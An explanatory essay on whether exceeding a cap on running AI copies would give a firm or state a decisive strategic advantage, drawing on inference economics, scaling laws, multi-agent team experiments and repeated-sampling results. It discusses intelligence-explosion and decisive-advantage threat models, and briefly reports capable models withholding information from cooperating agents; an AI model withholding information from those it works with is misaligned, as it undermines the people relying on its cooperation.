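# Would exceeding a cap on AI copies give a firm or state a decisive advantage?

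## What would a cap on AI copies limit, and what could a defector gain by breaking it?

A cap on AI copies is a hypothetical agreement under which firms or states each promise to run no more than a set number of AI instances at once. Like a limit on warheads or fishing boats, it lets every party keep the technology but restricts how much of it they use. A party that exceeds the cap is a defector, and the parties that keep to it are its compliant rivals. The excess factor, k, is the defector's number of copies divided by the permitted number, so a defector with k = 10 runs ten times as many copies as the agreement allows.

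Proposals to pause AI development altogether also raise the fear of defection. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on the automation of AI research, warns that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". A firm or state that broke a cap would gain less, because compliant rivals would still be running copies too. Its gain would be whatever the extra copies add to an AI workforce that its rivals also have.

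### Copies and the chips they run on

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. The file for Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion weights, takes up 500 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Anyone who has such a file can copy it for almost nothing, so developers pay for training once and use the result many times. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* estimates that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, while running an instance of it takes a few dozen.

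The main expense is running the model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the chips fetch weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. Operators usually run many processes from one loaded set of weights so that the processes can share each fetch, which is called batching. Each process works on its own task and keeps its own record of the text so far. A copy here means one such process, so a single set of loaded weights may support hundreds of copies.

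Batching more requests raises total output only up to a point. In an idealised calculation for a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips, Epoch AI finds a limit of about 870 simultaneous requests, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Beyond that, the chips' arithmetic capacity is fully used, so each additional request slows the others without raising total output. With 25,000 tokens of input, which is closer to what an AI agent on a longer job needs, the limit falls to 130.

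Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* roughly estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI could run 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, counting only tasks that AI could already perform. OpenAI then had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, around 44% of its computing power. From that figure and usage statistics, Epoch AI estimated a capacity of some 19 trillion tokens a day. The number of workers this represents depends on how many tokens a day's work takes. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours would use about 240,000 tokens, which implies 80 million workers. But on software tasks GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which implies somewhere between 2.4 and 24 million workers. The estimate of 7 million combines these two approaches.

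A digital worker in this sense is a quantity of work, not a running process. Dividing the 19 trillion tokens by the output of a copy that writes 35 tokens a second around the clock gives a crude count of about six million processes. Both numbers go out of date quickly as computing power grows. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025.

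The count also depends on how fast each copy runs, because the same chips can support many slow copies or a few fast ones. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, sets out why. For a model on a single chip, with short texts, the time per token is

max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

where N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the speed at which the chip reads memory, C its arithmetic speed and b the number of processes in the batch. The first term is the time for reading the weights and the second the time for arithmetic. The chip time that each token costs is this figure divided by b. Small batches are therefore expensive: few processes share the cost of reading the weights. To make each copy faster, the operator has to spread the model over several chips, each of which reads only its part. The chips then spend time waiting for one another's messages, and this waiting grows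 with the number of chips, so that past some point more hardware makes the copy slower. For Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, Erdil puts the maximum on H100 chips at 152 tokens a second, reached with 24 of them.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the hardware appendix to a scenario of rapid AI development, estimates how many copies of a model with ten trillion weights could run on 1,000 specialised 2027 chips. The chips could run about 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Each fast copy is thirty times quicker, but the total output is only about a fifteenth as large. These are guesses about hardware that did not exist when the forecast appeared, but the trade-off between speed and total output follows from the mechanics that Erdil describes.

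This complicates any cap that counts only copies. A compliant firm with spare chips could recover some of the work it gave up by running its permitted copies faster, though this would use a lot of chip time. To that extent, k overstates the defector's gain.

### Two ways to break the cap

The defector can start more copies on the chips it already has, or it can get more chips. These are quite different violations.

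The easiest way for a defector to run more copies on the same chips is to run each one more slowly. If the chips were already busy, ten times the copies at a tenth of the speed would do no more work than before, so this flagrant breach would gain the defector roughly nothing. To get more work out of its chips, it would have to take time away from other uses. AI 2027 forecasts that in early 2027 the leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run copies that do research, 30% for training, 27% to generate training data, 14% for experiments, 20% to serve customers and 3% for monitoring. Running ten times as many research copies at the same speed would take 60%. Even if the company cut off every customer, it would need another 34 percentage points, mostly from training, data generation and experiments, which the research copies need in order to be useful. The forecast keeps the share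 for research copies at 6% through 2027, on the grounds that a larger share would leave the company with plenty of research labour but too few chips for experiments.

A defector gives up much less by breaking the cap when its chips would otherwise sit idle. A strict cap could itself leave chips idle, since compliant firms may own more hardware than their permitted copies can use. The end of a big training run could also leave chips idle. The chips that train a frontier model can probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, each writing about ten words a second, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a study of whether AI that does AI research would set off runaway progress.

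With additional chips, a defector can add copies without giving up training runs or customers. Many chips are outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together accounted for 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But most of the rest is already in use. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity for running models is growing 3.4-fold a year while demand for tokens grows about tenfold, so a defector would have to outbid other users or, if it is a state, commandeer their machines. The total number of chips also limits how many copies a defector can add, since a firm that runs its permitted copies on a tenth of the world's AI chips would need the world's entire supply to reach k = 10 at the same speed.

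### From extra copies to power over others

Even if the defector gets its extra copies running at full speed, they lead to dominance only if they get more work done, that work speeds up progress, the faster progress produces a larger lead, and the lead gives the defector power over its rivals. The gain can shrink at each step.

Economists describe each such step with an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. If a 1% increase in copies yields 0.8% more useful work, the elasticity is 0.8. The elasticities of successive steps multiply. If, for illustration, the elasticity is 0.8 from copies to work and 0.5 from research effort to the pace of research (the latter is the parallelization exponent, λ), the combined elasticity is 0.4. Ten times as many copies would then speed up research by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5.

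An elasticity below one means diminishing returns, with each additional copy adding less than the one before. One common reason is that copies have complements, which are inputs useful mainly in combination with them. A bakery with one oven gains little from a tenth baker. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is below one, the scarce input sets a ceiling on output, however abundant the others become. The complements of AI copies vary by field. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that technological change could be very rapid, but still predicts that mathematics and computer science will speed up more than drug development or high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

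Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the simplest arithmetic of a bottleneck. If a fraction f of a job runs S times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, then

speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/S)

If 80% of a job runs ten times faster, the whole job runs 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times faster. However much that 80% speeds up, the whole job can never run more than five times faster, because the other 20% still takes as long as before.

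Suppose rivals that comply with the cap have enough copies to do the 80% ten times faster, while the defector, with k = 10, does it a hundred times faster. The defector's whole job then runs 4.8 times faster than it would without AI, compared with 3.6 times for the rivals. Ten times the copies therefore make the defector only about 35% faster than its rivals. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that ten times the copies do the parallel part of the work ten times as fast.

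Anthropic reports having met a bottleneck of this kind. In the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, most of it written by the company's Claude models, and human review became the new constraint. The company adds that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. Anthropic has since started using an automated reviewer, and a retrospective test suggested that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This automation increased f in the formula. If copies learn to do enough of the remaining work to raise f from 0.8 to 0.95, the maximum speedup rises from five times to twenty times. Amdahl's law therefore sets a firm limit only when the division of labour is fixed, and improving AI changes that division.

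The defector's advantage also depends on whether the extra copies raise its output once or make it grow faster. If the defector and its rivals all double their capabilities every year, a one-time fourfold increase puts the defector two years ahead, and it stays two years ahead. If the copies instead let it quadruple its capabilities every year while its rivals double theirs, it is twice as capable as they are after one year and eight times as capable after three, and the gap keeps widening. Using the copies to write software for customers brings mostly a one-time gain. Growth might speed up if they work on improving the next model instead, as long as improvements don't become harder to find as fast as the copies get better at finding them.

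The final step in the chain is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. This bar is very high, and it depends on the capabilities of the rest of the world. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction, perhaps including safety from every existing or future attack. A defector could therefore become richer, better armed and more dangerous than any rival and still be far from a decisive advantage.

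### Compounding or a modest lead

Some expect extra copies to lead to dominance through a feedback loop, in which AI copies that do AI research make the software more efficient, which lets the same chips run more copies, which do still more research. For this loop to accelerate, according to Forethought, each doubling of software performance must take less than twice as much research as the one before. Forethought thinks the evidence makes this likely, but concedes that months-long training runs and shortages of computing power for experiments would slow the process. Under a cap, compliant rivals could use efficiency gains for better or faster models but not for more copies. A defector could use them for all three, so its k might grow even if it bought no more chips. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing towards superintelligence, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's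 claim that superintelligence, which such a loop could lead to, "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons".

Others expect a real but modest lead. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* summarises a workshop on automated AI research where some experts thought a dramatic acceleration possible and others saw a mundane extension of existing software tools. *The Manhattan Trap* itself allows that if AI spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably maintain rough military parity. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book hosted by KatjaGrace (2014), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. If change were slower, he saw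 little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

Few would deny that a vast and sudden lead could be decisive, but the two camps disagree about whether anyone can get one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might well give its owner a decisive advantage over competitors with today's systems, but none over competitors whose systems are only slightly behind. Aschenbrenner compares those who have superintelligence with those who don't. A defector that breaks a cap has more copies running than its rivals, but they have AI too, quite possibly the same models.

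## How much more do many cooperating copies get done than a few?

Ten times as many copies do ten times as much work only if they don't slow each other down. Copies working on unrelated jobs mostly don't. A thousand copies answering a thousand customers don't need to communicate, so output grows with the number of copies as long as there are enough customers. But the parts of a research programme or a large piece of software have to fit together, so copies that share such a project spend some of their time coordinating instead of doing the work.

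### What teamwork costs

Someone has to divide a job into tasks before many copies can share it. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert imagines a colleague who gains a great deal by handing out tasks to three or four AI agents. He thinks some people could still get more out of 30 or 40 agents, but doubts that many could come up with 300 or 400 tasks a day. He expects AI models to run into the same problem soon.

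Cooperating agents have to exchange messages, wait for pieces they depend on and merge their results. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the speed of teams of up to five copies of one model. Each team got 20 programming subtasks, such as the functions of a mathematics library. When the experimenters assigned the subtasks in advance, the median speed was 1.36 times that of a single agent. When the agents picked their own subtasks, it was 0.88 times, slower than one agent working alone.

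The self-organised agents edited the same file at the same time and silently overwrote each other's changes. They rewrote files that a teammate had finished, or started on a function before the functions it relied on existed. Their median run had 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned subtasks, and they spent more rounds exchanging messages without finishing anything. With fixed assignments, though, everyone had to wait for the slowest member. The median wait was 2.6 seconds a round, compared with 1.4 in the self-organised teams, where a fast agent could take over unfinished work.

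Teams also use more chip time. When most subtasks had to be done in sequence, teams with fixed assignments used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent but finished only 1.13 times as fast.

The number of possible conversations grows much faster than the team. Among n copies there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which makes 45 pairs for 10 copies, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, used this count in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* to help explain what programmers now call Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers also need briefing, which takes other people away from their own work.

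### Why a larger team can get less done

The computer scientist Neil Gunther turned these costs into a formula, the universal scalability law, which *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) dates to 1993. He devised it for computer processors, but Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, compares its pairwise term to Brooks's law, with people in place of processors. According to the formula, N workers together do the work of

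N / (1 + s(N − 1) + cN(N − 1))

workers who have no such costs. The parameter s stands for queueing. If a single reviewer has to approve every change, for example, copies will wait in line for that reviewer. The parameter c stands for the cost of keeping each pair of workers consistent. Each copy works from its own picture of the project, and whenever another copy changes something, that picture goes out of date. If c is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law and output levels off at 1/s.

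Suppose that s = 0.05, c = 0.0001 and a job would take one copy 1,000 hours. These values are illustrative, because Mieczkowski and colleagues compared their teams with Amdahl's law and left Gunther's for future work. Dividing the formula's denominator by N shows how each copy spends its time.

| Copies | Pairs | Own share of the work (hours) | Queueing (hours) | Keeping consistent (hours) | Total (hours) | Copies' worth of work |
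|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 45 | 100 | 45 | 0.9 | 145.9 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 10 | 49.5 | 9.9 | 69.4 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1 | 50 | 99.9 | 150.9 | 6.6 |

Going from 100 copies to 1,000 saves each copy nine hours of its own work but adds 90 hours of keeping up with the others, so the job takes more than twice as long. Output peaks at √((1 − s)/c) copies, which is about 97 here, and every copy beyond that makes the team slower. Even before the peak, output grows much more slowly than the number of copies. Going from 10 copies to 100 only doubles output, an elasticity of about 0.3.

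All this assumes that the copies share one job. Ten teams of 100, each with its own job, would do 144 times the work of one copy, and a hundred teams of ten would do 685 times the work of one copy. Gunther also discusses Gustafson's law, which assumes that the amount of work grows with the number of workers. Under that law, with s = 0.05, 1,000 copies would produce about 950 times the output of one, though he adds that linear growth has been hard to achieve in practice.

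A defector with k = 10 gains a lot if it has ten times as many separate projects worth doing, but much less if it wants to finish one project ten times sooner. A firm whose cap allows a hundred thousand copies would already have split them into many teams, so breaking the cap would mostly add more teams.

### Experiments with small teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when teams of agents beat a single agent. They compared 260 configurations of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). There were four kinds of team. Independent agents worked separately, and an aggregator simply joined their answers. Centralised teams worked under an orchestrator, an agent that hands out the work and checks the results. Decentralised teams debated among themselves, and hybrid teams had an orchestrator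 but could also talk to one another. Teams and single agents had the same prompts, tools and total token budget.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Best team against a single agent | Worst team against a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Workbench | office tasks with many tools | +6% | −11% |
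| Terminal-Bench | command-line work | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing faults in real software | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all six benchmarks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. The financial tasks suited teams because one agent could read the news while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations. In PlanCraft, by contrast, each step changes which steps are possible next. A single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team would send one agent to research the recipe, which any agent could look up instantly, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

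Teams took between 58% and 515% more turns than a single agent, depending on how the experimenters organised them. Independent agents also amplified errors 17-fold, and centralised teams about fourfold, as measured by the extra work that coordination failures caused. The share of failed tasks rose far less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times that of a single agent, so the damage was mostly wasted effort rather than wrong final answers.

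The most robust predictor of whether a team would help was how well a single agent did alone. Where a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks, adding others tended to make results worse. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, describes this threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal scaling principle. As models improve, a single agent passes 45% on more of today's tasks. But a defector would presumably use its extra copies on problems that a single copy can't yet solve, where a team has more room to help.

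Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total token budget as a single agent, and found that each agent had too little left for reasoning once teams grew beyond three or four. A defector that runs more copies on the same chips has the same problem. One that buys more chips can give every new copy a full budget, so these results probably underestimate how much it would gain from adding copies.

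Teams can also get worse as they grow. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* that accuracy rose with the first few copies and then fell. One to eight copies of the same model discussed each exam question in turn, and every copy read everything said so far. Doubling the number of copies therefore doubles both the number of readers and the length of what they read, so token use grows with the square of the team's size.

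To check that long texts alone weren't causing the decline, the researchers padded every discussion to the same length with filler. In abstract algebra, accuracy still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. But the test had only 17 questions, which each team answered three times, so the fall from 73% to 65% amounts to four answers out of 51. The models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, also date from 2024 and are far weaker than those of late 2026. Their smallest versions only got worse in teams, while the larger ones could benefit, which suggests that the best team size may shift as models improve. The copies also all discussed the same question, so the result applies more to committees than to a workforce that divides up a job.

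Software development is closer to what a defector would want from its copies. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents and rose in larger teams. This is weak evidence for an ideal team size, because an agent can also use few tokens by doing little, and the experiment didn't measure how the applications' quality changed with team size.

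Wu and colleagues then tried a structured team in which a coordinator assigns work to specialists and collects their results. On five applications, the team completed 85.7% of the required functions, compared with 82.0% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The team used about as many tokens but took an average of 214 seconds instead of 160, with most of the extra time spent on a single application. The difference in quality is too small to prove much over five tasks. Still, the result contrasts with Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), which reports that two models working together performed worse than one alone.

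### What large teams have achieved

Much larger teams have nevertheless finished substantial jobs. About 50 AI workflows ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, in 11 days. A workflow can start several agents, so well over 50 copies may have been working.

Porting a program suits a large team. The old program already settles what each part of the new one should do, so the copies have less to agree on, and they can test many parts separately by comparing them with the original. Designing a new program would involve many more decisions that affect every copy. It is also hard to tell how much the size of the team contributed without a similar port by five or ten workflows for comparison. For example, if ten would have needed 15 days, the other forty added little.

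A few experimental systems have used even more agents. Li and colleagues describe MacNet, an earlier system that arranges agents in a network and lets each pass its results only to certain others, so that no agent has to read everything the others write. As the network grew to hundreds or thousands of agents, performance followed a logistic curve, rising and then levelling off.

According to *Reasoning-Aware Prompt Orchestration* (2025), another system scaled almost linearly up to 500 agents, with coordination taking less than 10% of the computing time. Beyond that, agents spent a growing share of the time reaching agreement, and people occasionally had to step in to break deadlocks. The success rate fell from 95% with 10 agents to 84% with 1,000. These numbers need some caution because the paper's formula for memory use gives less than 10 gigabytes for 100 agents, but its table of measurements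 lists 15.4.

### What makes large teams cheaper to run

Work splits well when its pieces have clear boundaries, when someone can check each piece separately and when the workers rarely change the same thing. In Gunther's classification, text searches and read-only database queries can scale almost perfectly. Tasks in which many workers write to shared data, such as online reservations, scale worst. By the same logic, huge numbers of copies could search the scientific literature or look for bugs, but they would interfere with each other if they all tried to redesign one program.

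Hierarchy reduces the number of conversations. If 1,000 copies work in groups of ten, with a leader for each group, another leader for every ten groups and one at the top, the organisation needs 111 leaders and 1,110 links, compared with 499,500 links if every copy talked to every other. But each leader has to condense what the group found before passing it on, which loses some of the detail. Work can also pile up at the top while everyone waits for a decision.

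Small experiments hardly show this saving, because three workers form three pairs and connecting each of them to a coordinator also takes three links. This is consistent with the study by Kim and colleagues, in which centralised teams took slightly more turns than decentralised ones. The orchestrators in the centralised teams helped by catching errors.

With a shared memory, such as a common code base or a file of notes, a copy can look something up without interrupting the others. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) tested teams of one to seven agents with a memory that carried lessons from one task to the next. A small team that learned well over time could outperform a larger one, and larger teams always used more tokens per task. A shared memory only helps if the copies can find what they need in it. If each copy has to read all of it, the work of coordinating again grows with the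 square of the team's size.

Copies of a model can all begin work with the same knowledge of a project, which no group of people can do. An operator can let one copy study the code and the plan, then start a hundred more from that copy's record. This removes most of the briefing that, in Brooks's account, delays a late project further when people are added. It works best for short, separate tasks, because the copies' knowledge diverges as soon as they start different work. Kim and colleagues cite a result in which agents' understanding of their situation overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions.

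A common starting point doesn't guarantee cooperation either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping others and were all told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information with nothing to gain, and small rewards for sharing improved their results. For the models that failed through lack of skill, explicit rules for working together roughly doubled performance. Problems like these may be fairly easy to fix, and a defector with thousands of copies would have good reason to fix them.

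### From ten copies to thousands

Tests on small teams show how coordination goes wrong, but they are a poor guide to how much a team of thousands would lose. In the earlier example, the pairwise overhead c reduces the output of ten copies by 0.6%, which an experimenter would never notice among the random differences between runs. With 1,000 copies, it cuts the team's output from the work of 19.6 copies to that of 6.6. If c were a hundred times smaller, 1,000 copies would do the work of 19.2, close to the 19.6 that queueing alone would allow.

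Fitted curves have the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grows roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents. They tested teams of up to nine and used the curve to predict about 157 turns for a team of ten. For 1,000 agents, the same formula gives about 400,000 turns, but nobody would organise 1,000 agents the way they would organise four. The researchers leave open whether large groups would form specialised roles and hierarchies on their own or be overwhelmed by their own messages.

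The losses also vary between models. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that, on highly parallel tasks, teams of GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash fell short of the speed that Amdahl's law allows, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly below it. Values of s and c measured for one model may therefore be wrong for its successor.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes using a small pilot to estimate how many agents in a larger team would contribute independent evidence. One of the method's two parameters indicates whether extra agents keep adding evidence or the total reaches a hard limit. Such a pilot can help a firm choose how to organise a team, but it can't reveal problems that appear only at a larger scale. Firms that already run thousands of copies are best placed to measure those problems. They could test teams of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 without exceeding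 a generous cap, so a firm tempted to break the cap could estimate fairly well beforehand how much it would gain from larger teams.

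## Do identical copies working separately find different things?

Copies that never exchange messages avoid the overhead of teamwork, but they may waste time finding what another copy has already found. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and each copy picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies with the same prompt can therefore diverge within a few words and reach different answers. But every copy draws from the same probabilities, so if one copy almost never tries an approach, the others almost never try it either.

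### Repeated attempts at one problem

Suppose that each copy solves a problem with probability p and that one success is enough. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 1%, ten attempts give a 10% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give 63%. A defector's gain from making ten times as many attempts depends on p. The table compares rivals that can make 100 attempts at a problem with a defector that can make 1,000.

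| Chance per attempt | Rivals, 100 attempts | Defector, 1,000 attempts | Defector's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | almost 100% | none |
| 1% | 63% | almost 100% | 1.6-fold |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 6.6-fold |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 9.6-fold |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The extra attempts give no advantage on easy problems, which the rivals also solve, or on impossible ones. On problems where even a hundred attempts would probably fail, the chance of success rises almost in proportion to the number of attempts.

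Real collections of problems vary in difficulty. If half the problems have p = 2% and the other half p = 0, the average is still 1%, but a hundred attempts at each problem solve only 43% of them instead of 63%, and no number of attempts solves more than half. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that any spread in difficulty lowers the success rate below what the average p suggests. When many problems have a p close to zero, the unsolved share may shrink only as a power of n. For example, with an exponent of 0.3, ten times as many attempts would only halve the unsolved share.

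Repeated attempts can still achieve a lot. Bay and Yearick reanalysed logs from Brown and colleagues (2024), in which Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answered competition mathematics problems correctly in 27% of its attempts. With 10,000 attempts per problem, it answered 98% of the problems correctly at least once. Stronger models may benefit more. On programming tests, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that success rose more steeply with the number of attempts for models trained with more computing power. But people had already solved all these test problems, and open research problems probably include far more that any single attempt is very unlikely to solve.

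This makes the value of extra attempts hard to predict. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that results from n attempts per problem don't determine the success rate with more than n, however many problems the test includes. After a hundred failures, a problem with a one-in-10,000 chance of success per attempt looks much like an impossible one. A firm could measure success rates at higher attempt counts without exceeding its cap by making 1,000 attempts at each of a few problems instead of 100 at each of many.

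### Recognising the right answer

A correct answer among a thousand attempts is useful only if someone can identify it. Programmers can run tests, but many research questions have no quick check. The usual substitute is to let the copies vote, but adding votes can make the result worse. Suppose each copy gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. Among a thousand copies, at least one will almost certainly give the right answer, but the most common wrong answer will almost certainly win the vote, so the vote is less reliable than a single copy.

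Bay and Yearick measured the gap between producing a correct answer and selecting it, using 500 mathematics problems that a very small Llama model had attempted 256 times each. At least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on only 45%. Choosing the most common answer had stopped improving much by about 64 attempts. *ScaleDiag* (2026) reports a similar gap for models that locate items on a computer screen. At least one of eight attempts was correct 5 to 11 percentage points more often than a single attempt, but choosing the most central of the eight locations changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points.

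Averaging has a limit too. Say a firm asks n copies how long a project will take and averages their estimates. Each estimate has some error, and the copies share part of it, perhaps because they all learned the same mistaken assumption in training. If v is the variance of each error and ρ the correlation between any two, the variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal shows that n correlated estimates are worth

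n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, ten copies are worth 2.7 independent estimates, a hundred are worth 3.26 and a thousand 3.33. A defector that went from a hundred copies to a thousand would gain practically nothing in accuracy. The limit doesn't apply to a search for one answer that someone can check, because there a single unusual copy can succeed where all the others fail.

Models from different developers also make correlated errors, so a firm that mixes them gets fewer independent opinions than it has models. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement in which the errors of nine different models acting as judges had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula, those nine are worth about two independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among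 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to test repeated attempts, because a computer can check a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems whose proofs can be checked this way, all posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős and unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. Five models each got one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's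 GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the problems at least once.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
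| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, so about eleven times the spending produced two and a half times as many solutions. This ratio is very rough because there were so few solutions. It also combines the effect of more attempts with the effect of longer ones, since every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300. Astra had disproved problem 1 during the benchmark run, but the solution didn't count because it had gone over budget. The length of the attempts may therefore have mattered as much as their number, and a firm that complies with the cap can let its permitted copies work for longer.

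On problems 74 and 126, every attempt succeeded, so a single copy would have been enough. But Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, judge after a first look that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. The two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same. Identical copies can evidently find different arguments, at least for results within their reach.

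Astra completed between two and five attempts at each of 56 of the problems it never solved, for a total of 172 attempts. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, there would still be about an 18% chance that all 172 would fail. The results are therefore consistent with a p of either 1% or zero. The difference matters to a defector because, at 1%, a hundred attempts at each problem would solve about 35 of the 56. At $300 an attempt, this would cost around $1.7 million. A large AI company could easily afford that, and its compliant rivals probably could too.

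Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, and that many of the solutions were among the over 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. AI could therefore solve at least some of the problems that Astra had failed to solve. The count doesn't separate the effect of better models from that of more attempts.

### How varied are the copies' ideas?

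Research involves deciding what to work on as well as proving given statements, and duplication among copies is easier to see in those decisions.

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared ideas from people and language models for products that students might buy. They scored each set of 100 ideas by how much the ideas differed in meaning, on average, so a higher score means more variety. All the AI scores in the table are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, except for the pool of four companies' models.

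| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| People | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| Sessions with different random personas | 0.757 |
| Problems picked from people's ideas | 0.739 |
| Sessions with different random design constraints | 0.735 |
| Standard prompt for many ideas at once | 0.679 |
| Separate sessions, one idea each | 0.452 |

Separate sessions with the same prompt, which is how uncoordinated copies would work, produced by far the least variety. When one session writes many ideas, its earlier ones are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. Copies working separately don't have each other's ideas, so each is likely to start with the same obvious one.

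Generating more ideas does help. For each of 200 human ideas, Terwiesch and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest idea from GPT-4o. Going from 100 AI ideas to 1,000 cut the average distance by about an eighth, from 0.546 to 0.478, with no sign of levelling off. The human idea farthest from any AI idea stayed almost as far away. In the same research, however, ideas from GPT-4 were seven times as likely as human ones to rank in the top tenth for appeal to customers. A firm that needs only one good product may not mind if most of its thousand ideas are similar.

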